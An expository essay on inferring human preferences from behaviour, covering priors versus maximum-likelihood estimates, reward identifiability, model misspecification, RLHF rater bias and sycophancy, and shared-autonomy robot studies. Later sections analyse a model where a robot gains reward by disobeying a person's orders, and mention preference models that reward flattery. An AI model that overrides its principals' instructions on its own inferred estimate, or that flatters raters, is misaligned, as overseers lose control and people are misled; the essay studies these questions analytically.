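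The more serious difficulty for policies is that length depends on the language. In a language with a command for "archive everything except receipts", that policy might take 10 bits and "archive everything" 14, which makes the first 16 times as probable. In another language, the lengths could be reversed. For general-purpose programming languages, the difference in length is limited because a program can include a translator from one language to another. But a translator may be thousands of bits long, and a history of a few dozen actions can't outweigh a prior difference of that size. Choosing a language is therefore much like choosing a scale for $p$. Simplicity also fails to separate what a person wants from the mistakes they make, even when everyone agrees on the language.

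### Priors as conventions

The rules described so far began mostly as attempts to represent ignorance, but Kass and Wasserman observe that statisticians now rarely claim to have found the one prior that represents it. Jeffreys came to think that people could settle on priors by international agreement, as they do with units of measurement. *Reference Analysis* likewise presents its priors as standards for scientific communication, not as descriptions of personal beliefs.

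A prior that statisticians agree on helps two laboratories compare their results, but it is less useful to a person whose assistant has misunderstood them, because the statisticians' agreement isn't evidence about what that person wants. Records of what other users wanted are some evidence, though those users may have wanted different things from this person.

The choice of prior matters little with enough data, and Kass and Wasserman consider the Jeffreys prior and its variants reasonable in that case. But they warn that it is "dangerous to put faith in any 'default' solution" when there are few observations for each unknown quantity. An assistant has too few observations in this sense if it has watched its user handle four newsletters and now has to deal with a hundred senders.

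## When the prior changes the answer

The number of observations that counts as "few" depends on how strong the prior is and how much each action reveals about the person. With two candidate policies, we can calculate exactly when the prior outweighs the data.

### The threshold for two policies

Suppose policy $B$ fits the history better than policy $A$, so the MLE is $B$. Dividing Bayes' rule for $A$ by Bayes' rule for $B$ and taking logarithms gives

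$$\log\frac{P(A\mid h)}{P(B\mid h)} = \log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} - \log\frac{P(h\mid B)}{P(h\mid A)}$$

The MAP estimate is $A$ when the right-hand side is positive. So the MAP and maximum likelihood estimates differ when the log prior odds against the better-fitting policy exceed its log-likelihood advantage. With more than two candidates, they differ if this holds for the MLE against any other candidate.

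In the newsletter example, the prior odds for "archive" are 19 to 1, or log odds of 2.94. If the user acts as intended with probability $r$, each deletion adds $\log\frac{r}{1-r}$ to the log odds for "delete" and each archived newsletter subtracts the same amount, so only the net number of deletions matters. At 90% reliability, each deletion adds 2.20, and a net two deletions are needed to overturn the prior. At 60%, each adds only 0.41, and a net eight are needed.

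A net eight takes much longer than eight newsletters to build up, because an unreliable user keeps cancelling their own evidence. If the user wants newsletters deleted, the average advantage that each newsletter gives to "delete" is the KL divergence between the predictions of the two policies:

$$D = r\log\frac{r}{1-r} + (1-r)\log\frac{1-r}{r} = (2r-1)\log\frac{r}{1-r}$$

This is 1.76 at 90% and 0.081 at 60%. Dividing 2.94 by these numbers gives about 1.7 and 36 newsletters. The exact averages are a little higher, at 2.5 and 40, because the lead has to be a whole number of deletions.

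| Reliability | Net deletions needed | 2.94 divided by $D$ | Average newsletters until the MAP estimate switches | Chance of ever switching if the user wants "archive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 2 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 1.2% |
| 75% | 3 | 5.4 | 6 | 3.7% |
| 60% | 8 | 36 | 40 | 3.9% |

The last column shows the benefit of the prior. The MLE becomes "delete" as soon as deletions lead by one, and for a 60% reliable user who wants newsletters archived, this happens at some point with probability 2/3. The prior cuts that probability to about 4%, but it delays the right answer for users who want newsletters deleted. The MLE first gets their policy right after 5 newsletters on average, and the MAP estimate after 40. If 19 users in 20 really do want archiving, the prior is worth the delay. If that figure came from an unrepresentative group, it may not be. In Syed and Schapire's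 mazes, some priors helped when there was little data and hurt when there was more.

### Why the prior usually washes out

The prior contributes a fixed amount to the log-posterior odds, while the likelihood contributes a new term with every observation. By the law of large numbers, the average of these terms approaches the KL divergence. If $\pi^*$ is the true policy, then after $N$ observations the log-posterior odds of $\pi^*$ against a rival $\pi$ are roughly

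$$\log\frac{P(\pi^*)}{P(\pi)} + N\, D(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi)$$

The second term grows without limit. For a finite list of candidates, the posterior probability of the true policy therefore approaches 1, and from some point on the MLE and the MAP estimate are both the true policy. This requires that:

- the prior gives the true policy a positive probability;
- every rival predicts something different about the observations, so that $D$ is above zero;
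- the likelihood correctly describes how the person's actions arise, including whether they are independent.

For continuous quantities, the corresponding result is the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. It also requires a smooth likelihood, a true value that is not on the edge of the range, and a prior density that is positive and continuous around that value. The posterior then approaches a normal distribution centred on the MLE, with variance $1/(N\,I(\theta))$ for a single quantity, where $I(\theta)$ is the Fisher information. This limit doesn't depend on the prior.

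The prior's effect also fades faster than the random error in the data. Suppose a user archives 70% of newsletters, and the learner adds one imaginary archived newsletter and one imaginary unarchived one. This moves the estimate by $0.4/(N+2)$. After 100 newsletters, the shift is 0.4 percentage points, while the standard error is 4.6 points.

The theorem assumes a fixed number of unknown quantities. If a user subscribes to a new sender for every four newsletters that arrive, and each sender needs its own estimate, the learner will have four observations per sender even after ten years. The prior will then matter as much for the newest sender as it did for the first.

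### Policies with no prior probability

The theorem fails most simply when the user's true policy has a prior of zero. Suppose the user wants newsletters from half of their senders deleted and the rest archived, but the assistant considers only two policies, "archive everything" and "delete everything", each with a 10% slip rate. Deletions and archivings arrive about equally often, so the difference between their counts drifts up and down, and each newsletter multiplies or divides the posterior odds by nine. After 100 newsletters, there is an 84% chance that the assistant is at least 99% sure of one of these two wrong policies.

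Suppose the assistant assigns a prior probability of 0.001 to a third policy that archives or deletes at random. This policy gives each observation a probability of 0.5. When equal numbers of newsletters have been archived and deleted, the probabilities under "archive everything" have a geometric mean of only 0.3, the square root of 0.9 × 0.1. The third policy therefore becomes the MAP estimate after 14 newsletters, seven archived and seven deleted. It isn't the intended policy either, but the assistant could infer from its selection that the other candidates fit badly.

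Policies often get a prior of zero implicitly, by being left off the list of candidates, as with the programs that Jha and colleagues' language model never wrote. An MLE over the same list can't choose those policies either, so dropping the prior doesn't help unless the learner also adds candidates.

### Situations that never come up

If a situation never came up, every choice of action in it fits the person's history equally well. No action has a log-likelihood advantage, so the slightest prior preference determines the MAP estimate there.

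A learner estimating a reward can still learn from situations the person never visited, because avoiding them was a choice. Suppose a colleague who never makes mistakes loses 1 unit of reward per step and walks 3 steps to get coffee worth 5 to them. They ignore a basement 10 steps away. The basement can't be worth more than 12, or they would have gone there. But it could be worth 0 or −100, and the difference matters if a robot is considering a route through the basement.

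Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) made this precise in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* by asking what unlimited amounts of each kind of data could reveal. If a person always acts optimally, their behaviour leaves the reward in situations they never visit almost unconstrained, apart from limits like the 12 above. A noisily rational person eventually tries every action, so their behaviour carries information about every situation they can reach. Their mistakes therefore help the learner, although a very reliable person may take a long time to try every action.

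### Rewards that no behaviour can separate

Even with data from every situation, different rewards can imply the same behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the most important family of such rewards. Give each situation $s$ any number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and add to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ the amount

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

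where $\gamma$ is the factor by which the person discounts rewards one step later. Over a path $s_0, s_1, s_2, \ldots$ each potential enters once with a plus sign and once, one step later, with a minus sign. Everything cancels except $-\Phi(s_0)$ and a term for the end of the path. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that in tasks with an end, this last term must not depend on the person's actions, and that setting the potential of every final situation to zero ensures this. Every policy's total then changes by the same constant, so the best policy is still the best.

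For example, a colleague may get a reward of 10 for reaching the coffee machine and nothing on the way. Without discounting, a potential of 6 for the corridor turns this into 6 for entering the corridor, 4 for going on to the machine and −6 for turning back. The trip still earns 10 in total, and walking in and out of the corridor still earns nothing, even though the second reward seems to describe someone who likes being in the corridor.

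Adding a potential lowers the value of every action in $s$ by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, which cancels in the formula for the noisily rational person's choices. Each history therefore has the same probability under both rewards, so their posterior odds always equal their prior odds.

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other change to the rewards for transitions, except multiplying the reward by a positive number, alters the best policy in at least some environments. For example, a bonus of 1 for each step towards the coffee machine, with no penalty for steps away, would reward someone for pacing back and forth.

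How much this matters depends on how the learner will use the estimate. Skalse and colleagues call ambiguity harmless when every reward that fits the data leads to the same result for the intended use. If the learner only needs the best policy for the environment in which it watched the person, most kinds of data are good enough. A noiseless ranking is one exception. If we know only that someone ranks coffee above tea and tea above water, we can't predict whether they would choose tea for certain or a coin toss between coffee and water. We can work this out from noisy comparisons, because the frequency of mistakes shows how strongly the person prefers one drink to another, provided that the noise has exactly the assumed form.

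A new environment can turn harmless ambiguity into a serious problem. Suppose someone walks to work, which is worth 1 to them, instead of taking a bus that is late half the time. Three possible rewards for the bus all have an average of zero:

| Reward if on time / late | Value when on time 50% of the time | Value when on time 90% of the time | Best choice under the new timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
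| 10 / −10 | 0 | 8 | Bus |
| 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 | Walk |
| −10 / 10 | 0 | −8 | Walk |

All three explain the person's behaviour equally well under the old timetable, however long the learner watches, but they disagree about what the person should do under the new one. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action's consequences have changed, then for any value we choose, some reward fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives the action that value. The result assumes that the reward can depend on what happens after the action, as it does in the bus example. A learner could resolve this case by asking whether the person prefers to arrive on time, or by watching them under several timetables.

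A second example comes from economics, which studies a closely related problem called *dynamic discrete choice*. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a policy over $|S|$ situations and $|A|$ actions has $|S|(|A|-1)$ free numbers, but a reward has $|S||A|$, so the learner needs at least $|S|$ further assumptions. The paper also describes an estimate that differs from the true reward by a potential term, with the person's value function as the potential. In the maximum causal entropy model, this estimate is the logarithm of each action's probability. It explains the observed behaviour perfectly. But if the person used to walk around a table, the estimate penalises steps that would have run into it, so a learner has a reason to keep avoiding that spot after the table is gone.

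Beliefs raise the same problem. A person may avoid the bus because they dislike it or because they wrongly think it is always late. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies what an observer can still conclude about an agent's actions in changed conditions when the agent's beliefs about the world are uncertain. Sometimes a known reward resolves the ambiguity. *Dynamic Discrete Choice* gives the example of a player serving in a game, where winning counts as 1 and losing as 0, which helps the analyst work out the player's beliefs.

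### What a person wants and how they err

The examples so far assume that the learner knows how people turn wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens if it has to learn this as well. Their argument starts from three premises:

1. A person's policy comes from a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns rewards into policies and includes all of the person's skills and biases. So $\pi = p(R)$.
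2. The learner knows the policy and the environment perfectly, but has no other information about $p$ or $R$.
3. The learner's prior favours pairs $(p, R)$ with short descriptions, in a programming language that can express simple operations briefly.

Without the third premise, the learner can't conclude anything about the reward, because for any reward, some planner turns it into the observed policy. If every reward is possible, then whatever the learner does, its loss under some reward is at least half the maximum possible. Armstrong and Mindermann take this last result from Everitt and colleagues.

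Armstrong and Mindermann construct three silly explanations and show that simplicity doesn't rule them out. The right-hand column applies each to a user who archives every newsletter.

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the user |
|---|---|---|
| Follows $\pi$ whatever the reward is | Zero for everything | Has no wishes and archives anyway |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action $\pi$ prescribes, 0 otherwise | Wants only to press "archive" |
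| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action $\pi$ prescribes, 0 otherwise | Hates archiving and always does what they hate |

Every pair that produces the policy contains enough information to reconstruct it, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. These three add only a few instructions to that description, so they are among the shortest pairs possible. Any sensible pair also has a counterpart that reverses the reward and uses a planner that reverses it again before planning. The counterpart produces the same policy but implies that the person wants the opposite of everything. If the two reversals add five bits to the description, a simplicity prior favours the sensible pair by only 32 to 1. Both pairs predict every action perfectly, so observing more behaviour will not raise those odds.

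Unlike the ambiguity about the bus, this one would remain even if we watched the person under a hundred timetables. A trainer who wants "delete" but is right only 20% of the time poses a small version of the same problem, because their feedback looks just like that of a reliable trainer who wants "archive".

The weakest step is the claim that a sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann present as a conjecture. They argue that a sensible pair has to specify the size of every bias in every situation, that judgements of rationality vary between cultures and even within one person, and that nobody has found a simple procedure for inferring wants from behaviour. One reply is that these points show that the sensible pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the policy. People's behaviour presumably comes from something like wants and planning,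 so the shortest way to describe the behaviour might be to specify the sensible pair, and the degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer. This reply seems right as a criticism of the proof. But the reversed pair would still be only a few bits more complex than the sensible one, and a mind may not divide neatly into a planner and a reward.

Another reply is that the argument would also count against simplicity in physics, where it works well. Physicists, too, split events into laws and starting conditions, and they could put everything into the starting conditions and leave the laws empty. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because physicists can set up new starting conditions and check whether the laws still hold, whereas no experiment on behaviour can distinguish a want from a reversed want combined with a reversed planner.

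A third reply is that people can tell us what they want. This helps in practice, but speaking is also behaviour. To use the statement "I meant to archive that" as evidence, the learner has to assume that people usually tell the truth about their wishes, and someone whose planner is reversed would say the opposite of what they want.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people constantly judge what others want, and often agree. They conclude that people share assumptions beyond simplicity, called *normative assumptions*. So the result shows that behaviour and simplicity alone aren't enough to learn what people want, but it doesn't show that the extra assumptions have to be elaborate. Assuming that people are right more often than they are wrong is enough to exclude the trainer with the 20% success rate. The result matters only for a learner designed to correct the person's errors or pursue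 their goals by other means. A learner that only predicts or copies behaviour can use any of the pairs, because they all produce the same policy.

### A wrong model of the person

When the likelihood is wrong, more data can strengthen the wrong conclusion. Suppose a user wants to keep newsletters for reference but deletes 70% of them on impulse, while the assistant still assumes a 10% slip rate. After 20 newsletters, 14 deleted and 6 archived, the net count is 8. The odds for "delete" are $9^8/19$, or about 2.3 million to 1, and they keep growing. The MLE and the MAP estimate agree on the wrong policy. "Archive" would remain the MAP estimate only if its prior odds were more than 43 million to 1, and after 20 more newsletters with the same split, even those odds would be far too low.

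In general, the MLE approaches the candidate whose predictions are closest, in KL divergence, to what the person does, and so does the MAP estimate if that candidate has a positive prior. Neither estimate necessarily approaches what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and colleagues that found this weakness in the noisily rational model, where a repeated mistake looks like a preference.

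The assistant could add the impulse as a new candidate, "wants to archive but deletes 70% of the time". After the same 20 newsletters, the new candidate is about 22 times as likely as "wants to delete and succeeds 90% of the time". But if the assistant also allows for a user who wants to delete and succeeds only 70% of the time, that candidate predicts the same actions as the new one, and Armstrong and Mindermann's problem returns.

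In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out how far behaviour can depart from the standard models before the inferred reward goes wrong. Their later *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) found that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward. One source of this sensitivity appears in the noisily rational model, where a difference of less than one percentage point in behaviour can increase the inferred value gap by half. With $\beta = 1$, choosing an action 99% of the time implies a gap of 4.6, and choosing it 99.9% of the time implies a gap of 6.9.

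In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate note that people differ from the standard models in known ways. Most models assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, but experiments suggest that they discount the near future more steeply. Skalse and Abate also report that, in 2021, Chan and colleagues found that wrong models led to large errors, which shrank as the models improved.

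*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is more optimistic, showing that the learned reward can transfer to new environments about as well as the expert's own behaviour does, even if the expert is slightly mistaken about the goal. Within limits, a wrong rationality level only rescales the reward. The two results are compatible because they measure small errors differently. The 2026 paper assumes that a single reward close to the true one explains the expert's behaviour in every environment. Skalse and Abate allow any small change in behaviour, including changes that only a very different reward would explain. The 2026 paper's assumption fits the impulsive user poorly, because the reward that best explains their deletions has the wrong sign.

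People also change as they learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for modelling imperfect people assume a person's policy stays fixed, and studies how to infer a reward from someone who is still learning. Suppose a new user deletes 20 newsletters before finding the archive button and then archives 10. Under a fixed-policy model, the net 10 deletions give odds of about 180 million to 1 for "delete", even though the last ten actions are much better evidence of what the user wants.

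### One cause counted many times

Ten deletions that a user makes with a single click have one cause, as did the five deletions after the software update. If the assistant counts the ten deletions as independent decisions, the odds for "delete" are again about 180 million to 1. If it counts them as one decision, "archive" is still the MAP estimate.

Counting each decision ten times multiplies every log-likelihood by ten. The same policy still has the highest likelihood, so the MLE doesn't change. But the threshold for the MAP estimate falls by a factor of ten, as if the prior odds had been $19^{1/10}$, or about 1.3 to 1, instead of 19 to 1. Overcounting therefore removes most of the prior's effect. Unlike a bias, it doesn't push the estimate in a fixed direction, and enough separate decisions will eventually correct the error.

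Shared causes are more harmful when they push in one direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that when people compare language-model answers while in distress, their bias can survive averaging over many raters if they work under the same conditions. Suppose 30% of the comparisons come from distressed raters who always choose the more comforting answer, and the other raters choose the better answer 60% of the time. When the more comforting answer is the worse one, the better answer wins only 42% of comparisons, and collecting more comparisons makes the learner surer of the wrong ranking. These numbers are illustrative, as are the paper's, so the paper shows how the problem could arise but doesn't measure how large it is.

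The Bradley–Terry model can fail even if every recorded choice is sincere. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an example with four answers in which $b$ beats $d$ 98% of the time, $d$ beats $c$ 94% of the time and $c$ beats $b$ 64% of the time. No set of rewards can reproduce this cycle. People favour the group $\{a, b\}$ over $\{c, d\}$, as measured by the average log-odds between the groups, but the best-fitting rewards put the groups in the opposite order, even with unlimited data.

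In tests that isolated flattery and other surface features of answers, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that preference models disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of cases. The features had a correlation of 0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The researchers tested features they already suspected, so the rate for ordinary comparisons is probably lower. To correct the models, they added training pairs in which the answer with the suspect feature loses. Horter and colleagues instead let the rationality parameter vary from one comparison to the next, so that choices likely to reflect a bias count for less. Both methods require someone to know which bias to look for.

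A posterior compares the candidates only with each other, so it can put nearly all the probability on one candidate even when all of them fit badly. A learner can catch some of these cases by checking how well the most probable candidate predicts the data. A user who wants newsletters deleted and succeeds 90% of the time would delete 14 or fewer out of 20 only about 1% of the time, so the impulsive user's record should make the assistant suspicious. But if the impulse were stronger and the user deleted 90% of newsletters, the record would pass the check, because it would look the same as that of someone who wants them deleted.

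## Acting on a single estimate

Even if the prior and the model of the person are correct, a learner can do badly by acting on a single summary of the posterior. The best summary depends on how bad each kind of error is.

### What each estimate minimises

A loss function measures how bad each estimate would be for each possible truth. The learner wants the estimate with the lowest average loss over the posterior.

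The simplest loss function is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for any wrong answer and 0 for the right one. For a finite list of policies, the average loss from choosing $\pi$ is $1 - P(\pi \mid h)$, so the MAP estimate minimises it. The loss is the same whether a wrong choice is nearly right or disastrous.

For a number $\theta$, a common choice is the squared error. The average loss of an estimate $a$ is then

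$$\mathbb{E}[(\theta - a)^2 \mid h] = \mathrm{Var}(\theta \mid h) + (a - \mathbb{E}[\theta \mid h])^2$$

The learner can't change the first term, and the second is zero when $a$ is the posterior mean. If the loss is the absolute error instead, raising the estimate by a small $\delta$ increases the loss by $\delta$ when the true value lies below the estimate and reduces it by $\delta$ when the true value lies above. The expected increase and reduction are equal at the posterior median, which has half of the probability on each side.

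The 0–1 loss doesn't work for continuous quantities, because every exact guess is almost certainly wrong. The usual fix is to assign zero loss to estimates within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the truth. The best estimate is then the centre of the most probable interval of width $2\varepsilon$. If the posterior is smooth and has one peak, this estimate approaches the peak as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. But a fixed distance in $p$ isn't a fixed distance in log-odds, which is why the MAP estimate for three archived newsletters out of four moved from 0.75 to 0.67.

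The MLE minimises an average loss over a posterior only if the learner adds a prior. If that prior gives equal probability to every policy on a finite list, the MLE is also the MAP estimate and minimises the expected 0–1 loss.

In practice, mistakes are rarely equally harmful. In the newsletter example, the posterior for "delete" was 0.81 after two deletions. Suppose the user's loss is 10 if the assistant wrongly deletes a newsletter and 1 if it wrongly archives one. Deleting then has an expected loss of 0.19 × 10 = 1.9, and archiving has an expected loss of 0.81. The assistant should keep archiving until the probability of "delete" exceeds 10/11, or about 0.91, which happens after the third deletion.

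### An action that is best for neither goal

Sometimes the best action isn't the best one for any single goal. Suppose a robot has to bring a colleague a folder before a meeting. The colleague wants the blue folder with probability 0.6 and the red one with probability 0.4. The robot earns a reward of 1 for bringing only the right folder, −2 for bringing only the wrong one, and 0.5 for bringing both, because the extra weight slows it down.

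| Action | Colleague wants blue (0.6) | Colleague wants red (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring blue | 1 | −2 | −0.2 |
| Bring red | −2 | 1 | −0.8 |
| Bring both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The MAP estimate of the goal is "blue", and a robot that plans for it loses 0.2 on average. A robot that plans for a single goal will never bring both folders, because anyone who knew the goal would bring only one. To find that bringing both is better, the robot has to average the value of each action over the possible goals. Bringing only the blue folder beats bringing both when the probability $p$ that the goal is "blue" satisfies $p - 2(1-p) > 0.5$, or $p > 5/6$.

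### A robot that receives orders

Milli and colleagues studied the choice between estimates in a model where, in each round, a person orders an action and a robot either obeys or does something else. The reward for action $a$ in situation $s$ is $\theta \cdot \phi(s,a)$, where $\phi(s,a)$ is a list of the action's features and $\theta$ holds the weight the person gives to each. The person knows $\theta$ but makes mistakes, and the robot has to infer $\theta$ from the orders. Each round's situation is independent of earlier situations and of the robot's actions in them.

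The robot's obedience is the probability that it follows an order. Its *autonomy advantage* is the extra reward it expects compared with a robot that always obeys. The extra reward is zero whenever the robot follows the order, so a robot that always obeys can't have a positive advantage.

The best robot acts on the posterior mean of $\theta$. The reward is linear in $\theta$, so Ramachandran and Amir's argument for the mean applies to each round. Since the robot can always choose to obey, its expected reward is at least as high as an obedient robot's. Choi and Kim objected that acting on the mean can contradict what the person did, but in this model the robot can do better than an obedient one only by contradicting the person.

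If the person never makes mistakes, the optimal robot always obeys, because every $\theta$ still possible makes the latest order the best action, and so does their average. If the person does make mistakes, any robot whose estimate converges to the true $\theta$ eventually follows only the right orders. The MLE, the MAP estimate and the mean therefore usually lead to the same behaviour eventually, but they can differ a great deal in the early rounds.

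### The first order

Theorem 4 of the paper concerns the first order the robot receives. Milli and colleagues call an order undominated if some $\theta$ would make it the best action. If three actions have the features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), the middle action is dominated because its reward always lies halfway between the rewards of the other two.

After a single order, the MLE may be infinite, as it is for an answer that wins every comparison. The theorem therefore limits the length of the vector $\theta$ to some large number $K$. If $K$ is large enough for the situation, the robot that uses the MLE follows the first order exactly when the order is undominated. The proof has four steps:

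1. Take a $\theta$ that makes the ordered action the best one.
2. Scale it up until a noisily rational person would give that order with a probability above one half.
3. The MLE makes the order at least this probable, so under the MLE no other action is as probable.
4. A noisily rational person's most probable action is the one with the highest reward, so the ordered action is best according to the MLE, and the robot carries it out.

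A robot that plans for an estimate of $\theta$ cannot follow a dominated order, so if any such robot follows the first order, the MLE robot does too. By the theorem, robots using the MAP estimate or the posterior mean may also refuse an undominated order, and the MAP robot may refuse one that the optimal robot follows.

Milli and colleagues omit the counterexamples for lack of space, but we can construct a small one. Suppose that two actions are worth $\theta$ and $-\theta$, and the rationality parameter is 2. In this paper a larger parameter means a more careless person, so the probability that the person orders the first action is

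$$\frac{e^{\theta/2}}{e^{\theta/2} + e^{-\theta/2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta}}$$

The person orders the first action.

| $\theta$ | Prior | Probability of the order | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.475 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.982 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.993 | 0.29 |

The MAP estimate is −0.1, so the MAP robot disobeys and takes the second action. The posterior mean is about 2.6, so the optimal robot obeys. The MLE robot also obeys, because its estimate is 5. If $\theta$ is −0.1, disobeying gains only 0.2, but if $\theta$ is 4 or 5, it loses 8 or 10. On average, the MAP robot does about 5.1 worse than if it had obeyed.

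The MAP robot makes this mistake partly because the probability of a positive $\theta$ is split between two candidates, as it was among the three goals to the left of the colleague's desk. But it can make the same mistake without the split. If $\theta$ is −0.1 with a prior of 0.75 and 5 with a prior of 0.25, the posterior for −0.1 is 0.59, but the posterior mean is still about 2.0. The robot makes the mistake here because it ignores how much is at stake under each candidate.

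The optimal robot can also refuse a first order. Suppose $\theta$ is −1 with a prior of 0.8 and 1 with a prior of 0.2, and everything else is as before. After an order for the first action, the mean is about −0.19, so the optimal robot takes the second action while the MLE robot obeys. If the prior is right, obeying yields about 0.38 less on average than refusing. Milli and colleagues welcome the MLE robot's tendency to give people the benefit of the doubt. This makes sense if designers don't trust their priors, but the MLE robot does worse than the optimal robot when the prior is good. The guarantee also covers only the first order.

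### A wrong rationality parameter

Theorem 5 gives another reason to prefer the MLE. The likelihood depends on $\theta$ and the rationality parameter only through their ratio. If the robot assumes a parameter twice as large as the true one, its estimate of $\theta$ also doubles. This doubles the estimated reward of every action, so the MLE robot chooses the same action as it would have with the true parameter.

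The posterior mean does not have this property, because the prior assigns probabilities to particular values of $\theta$. In the last example, the order multiplied the odds of $\theta = 1$ by $e$, or about 2.7, which wasn't enough to overcome prior odds of 4 to 1 against it. With a rationality parameter of 1 instead of 2, the order would multiply the odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4, and the optimal robot would obey. The MAP robot would also switch to obeying, while the MLE robot obeys in both cases.

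The argument requires that any possible $\theta$ can be scaled up or down and still be possible, which is not true of a short list of values. Suppose $\theta$ must be −0.1, 4 or 5, and the person faces the same choice ten times, ordering the first action six times and the second four. With a parameter of 2, a person whose $\theta$ is 4 would order the second action only 2% of the time, so the MLE is −0.1 and the robot prefers the second action. With a parameter of 20, the same person would order it 40% of the time, so the MLE is 4 and the robot prefers the first. The limit on the length of $\theta$ in Theorem 4 can cause the same problem if the estimate reaches that limit.

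The theorem also assumes that people are noisily rational and that only the amount of noise is uncertain, so it doesn't cover a bias like the impulsive user's.

One limit of the case for the posterior mean is that it assumes a linear reward. Suppose a person is equally likely to want 18 or 24 degrees, and is comfortable only within one degree of the right temperature. Setting the thermostat to the mean, 21 degrees, would leave them uncomfortable in either case, so 18 or 24 would be better. The thermostat should average the reward of each setting over the two possibilities, rather than average the preferred temperatures.

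When rounds are independent, the robot has no reason to act in order to learn, because it receives the same orders whatever it does. In a task with several steps, a slightly worse action now might lead to a situation where the person's next choice reveals much more about what they want. A robot that acts only on its current mean would miss this opportunity.

### Missing and extra features

Milli and colleagues also simulated the MLE robot. Each round offered ten actions with ten features each, and the features and the person's weights came from normal distributions. The robot earned more than an obedient one, and its advantage approached the largest possible. It also became less obedient, until it followed only the best orders. When the person was more careless, the robot had more to gain in the long run but learned more slowly.

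In a further test, the robot had the wrong list of features. When the list included irrelevant features, the robot was more obedient than with the right list, and it still reached the maximum advantage in the end. When the list was missing features, the robot was less obedient than it should have been, and it sometimes did worse than if it had always obeyed.

If the robot knows only one feature, only the actions with the highest and lowest values of that feature can be best. With ten actions, the robot will refuse the other eight however often the person orders them. With ten random features and ten actions, every action is best for some $\theta$, so the MLE robot follows the person's first order, whatever it is, if its limit on $\theta$ is loose enough.

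Milli and colleagues used this difference to detect missing features. Their robot obeys for the first ten rounds and checks whether it would have followed each order if that order had been the first. If it would have refused many of them, its list of features is probably incomplete, and it keeps obeying. Otherwise it starts acting on the MLE. This robot did better than the plain MLE robot when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

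However, the check can fail to detect that the robot's model is missing features. If the person cares about twenty features and the robot knows only ten of them, each of the ten actions can still be best for some $\theta$, and the robot would pass.

### Helping before the goal is clear

Experiments on *shared autonomy*, in which a person and a computer control a robot together, tested these ideas with people. The person steers with a joystick while the computer infers the goal and helps. A common design, *predict-then-act*, waits until it is confident about one goal, then helps with it. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) proposed helping with all the possible goals at once.

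Let $C_g(a)$ be the cost of reaching goal $g$ if the robot first makes the movement $a$. Their robot looks for the movement with the lowest expected cost,

$$\sum_g P(g \mid h)\, C_g(a)$$

If all the objects are in front of the hand, moving forward helps with every goal, so the robot can move forward before identifying which object the person wants. If the hand is midway between two equally likely objects, no movement helps with both, and the robot waits for the person to steer.

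The posterior uses Ziebart and colleagues' maximum entropy model, but only the joystick input counts as evidence. If the robot also counted its own movements, it would move toward the most probable goal and then treat that movement as further evidence for that goal.

Finding the best plan exactly is too hard with continuous movements, so the method, hindsight optimisation, evaluates actions as if the robot would learn the goal at the next moment. The robot therefore never moves just to find out what the person wants. Javdani and colleagues accept this because the person keeps steering anyway, and because people tend to get frustrated when a machine treats them as a source of answers.

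In their first study, ten people with experience in robotics used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They were faster and moved the joysticks less with the new method than with predict-then-act. But they leaned towards predict-then-act, with an average of 2.9 on a scale from 1 (prefer predict-then-act) to 7 (prefer the new method), although with so few people the difference from neutral was not statistically significant. They felt more in control with predict-then-act, and one person disliked the feeling that the new method had "a mind of its own".

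Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) added a harder task in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*. They asked 23 able-bodied people to position a fork held by a robot arm above one of three bites of food, and analysed the results from 22. The joystick controlled only two directions at a time, so people had to keep switching modes to move and rotate the fork. Participants tried four methods: the two from the first study, steering without help, and a fully automatic robot that chose a bite itself.

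Predict-then-act helped for only 31% of the time and took 29.4 seconds on average to reach its confidence threshold. With help for all goals at once, people finished the whole positioning task in 18.5 seconds on average. They also succeeded more often than with predict-then-act, switched modes less and moved the joystick less. Eight of the 22 people never switched modes. Predict-then-act was not significantly faster than steering without help.

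This time people liked the new method more than predict-then-act and ranked it higher. Javdani and colleagues suggest that the timing of the help explains the change. The tedious part of the feeding task was turning the fork face down, which came at the start, before the predictor could identify the intended bite with confidence. In the grasping task, people could steer towards an object first and leave the turning to the robot.

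The fully automatic robot was the fastest, but on average people ranked it below steering without help (the difference was not statistically significant). One person complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". With the method that helped with all goals, if the camera had located a bite slightly wrong, the robot kept pulling the fork back to the wrong spot while the person tried to correct it.

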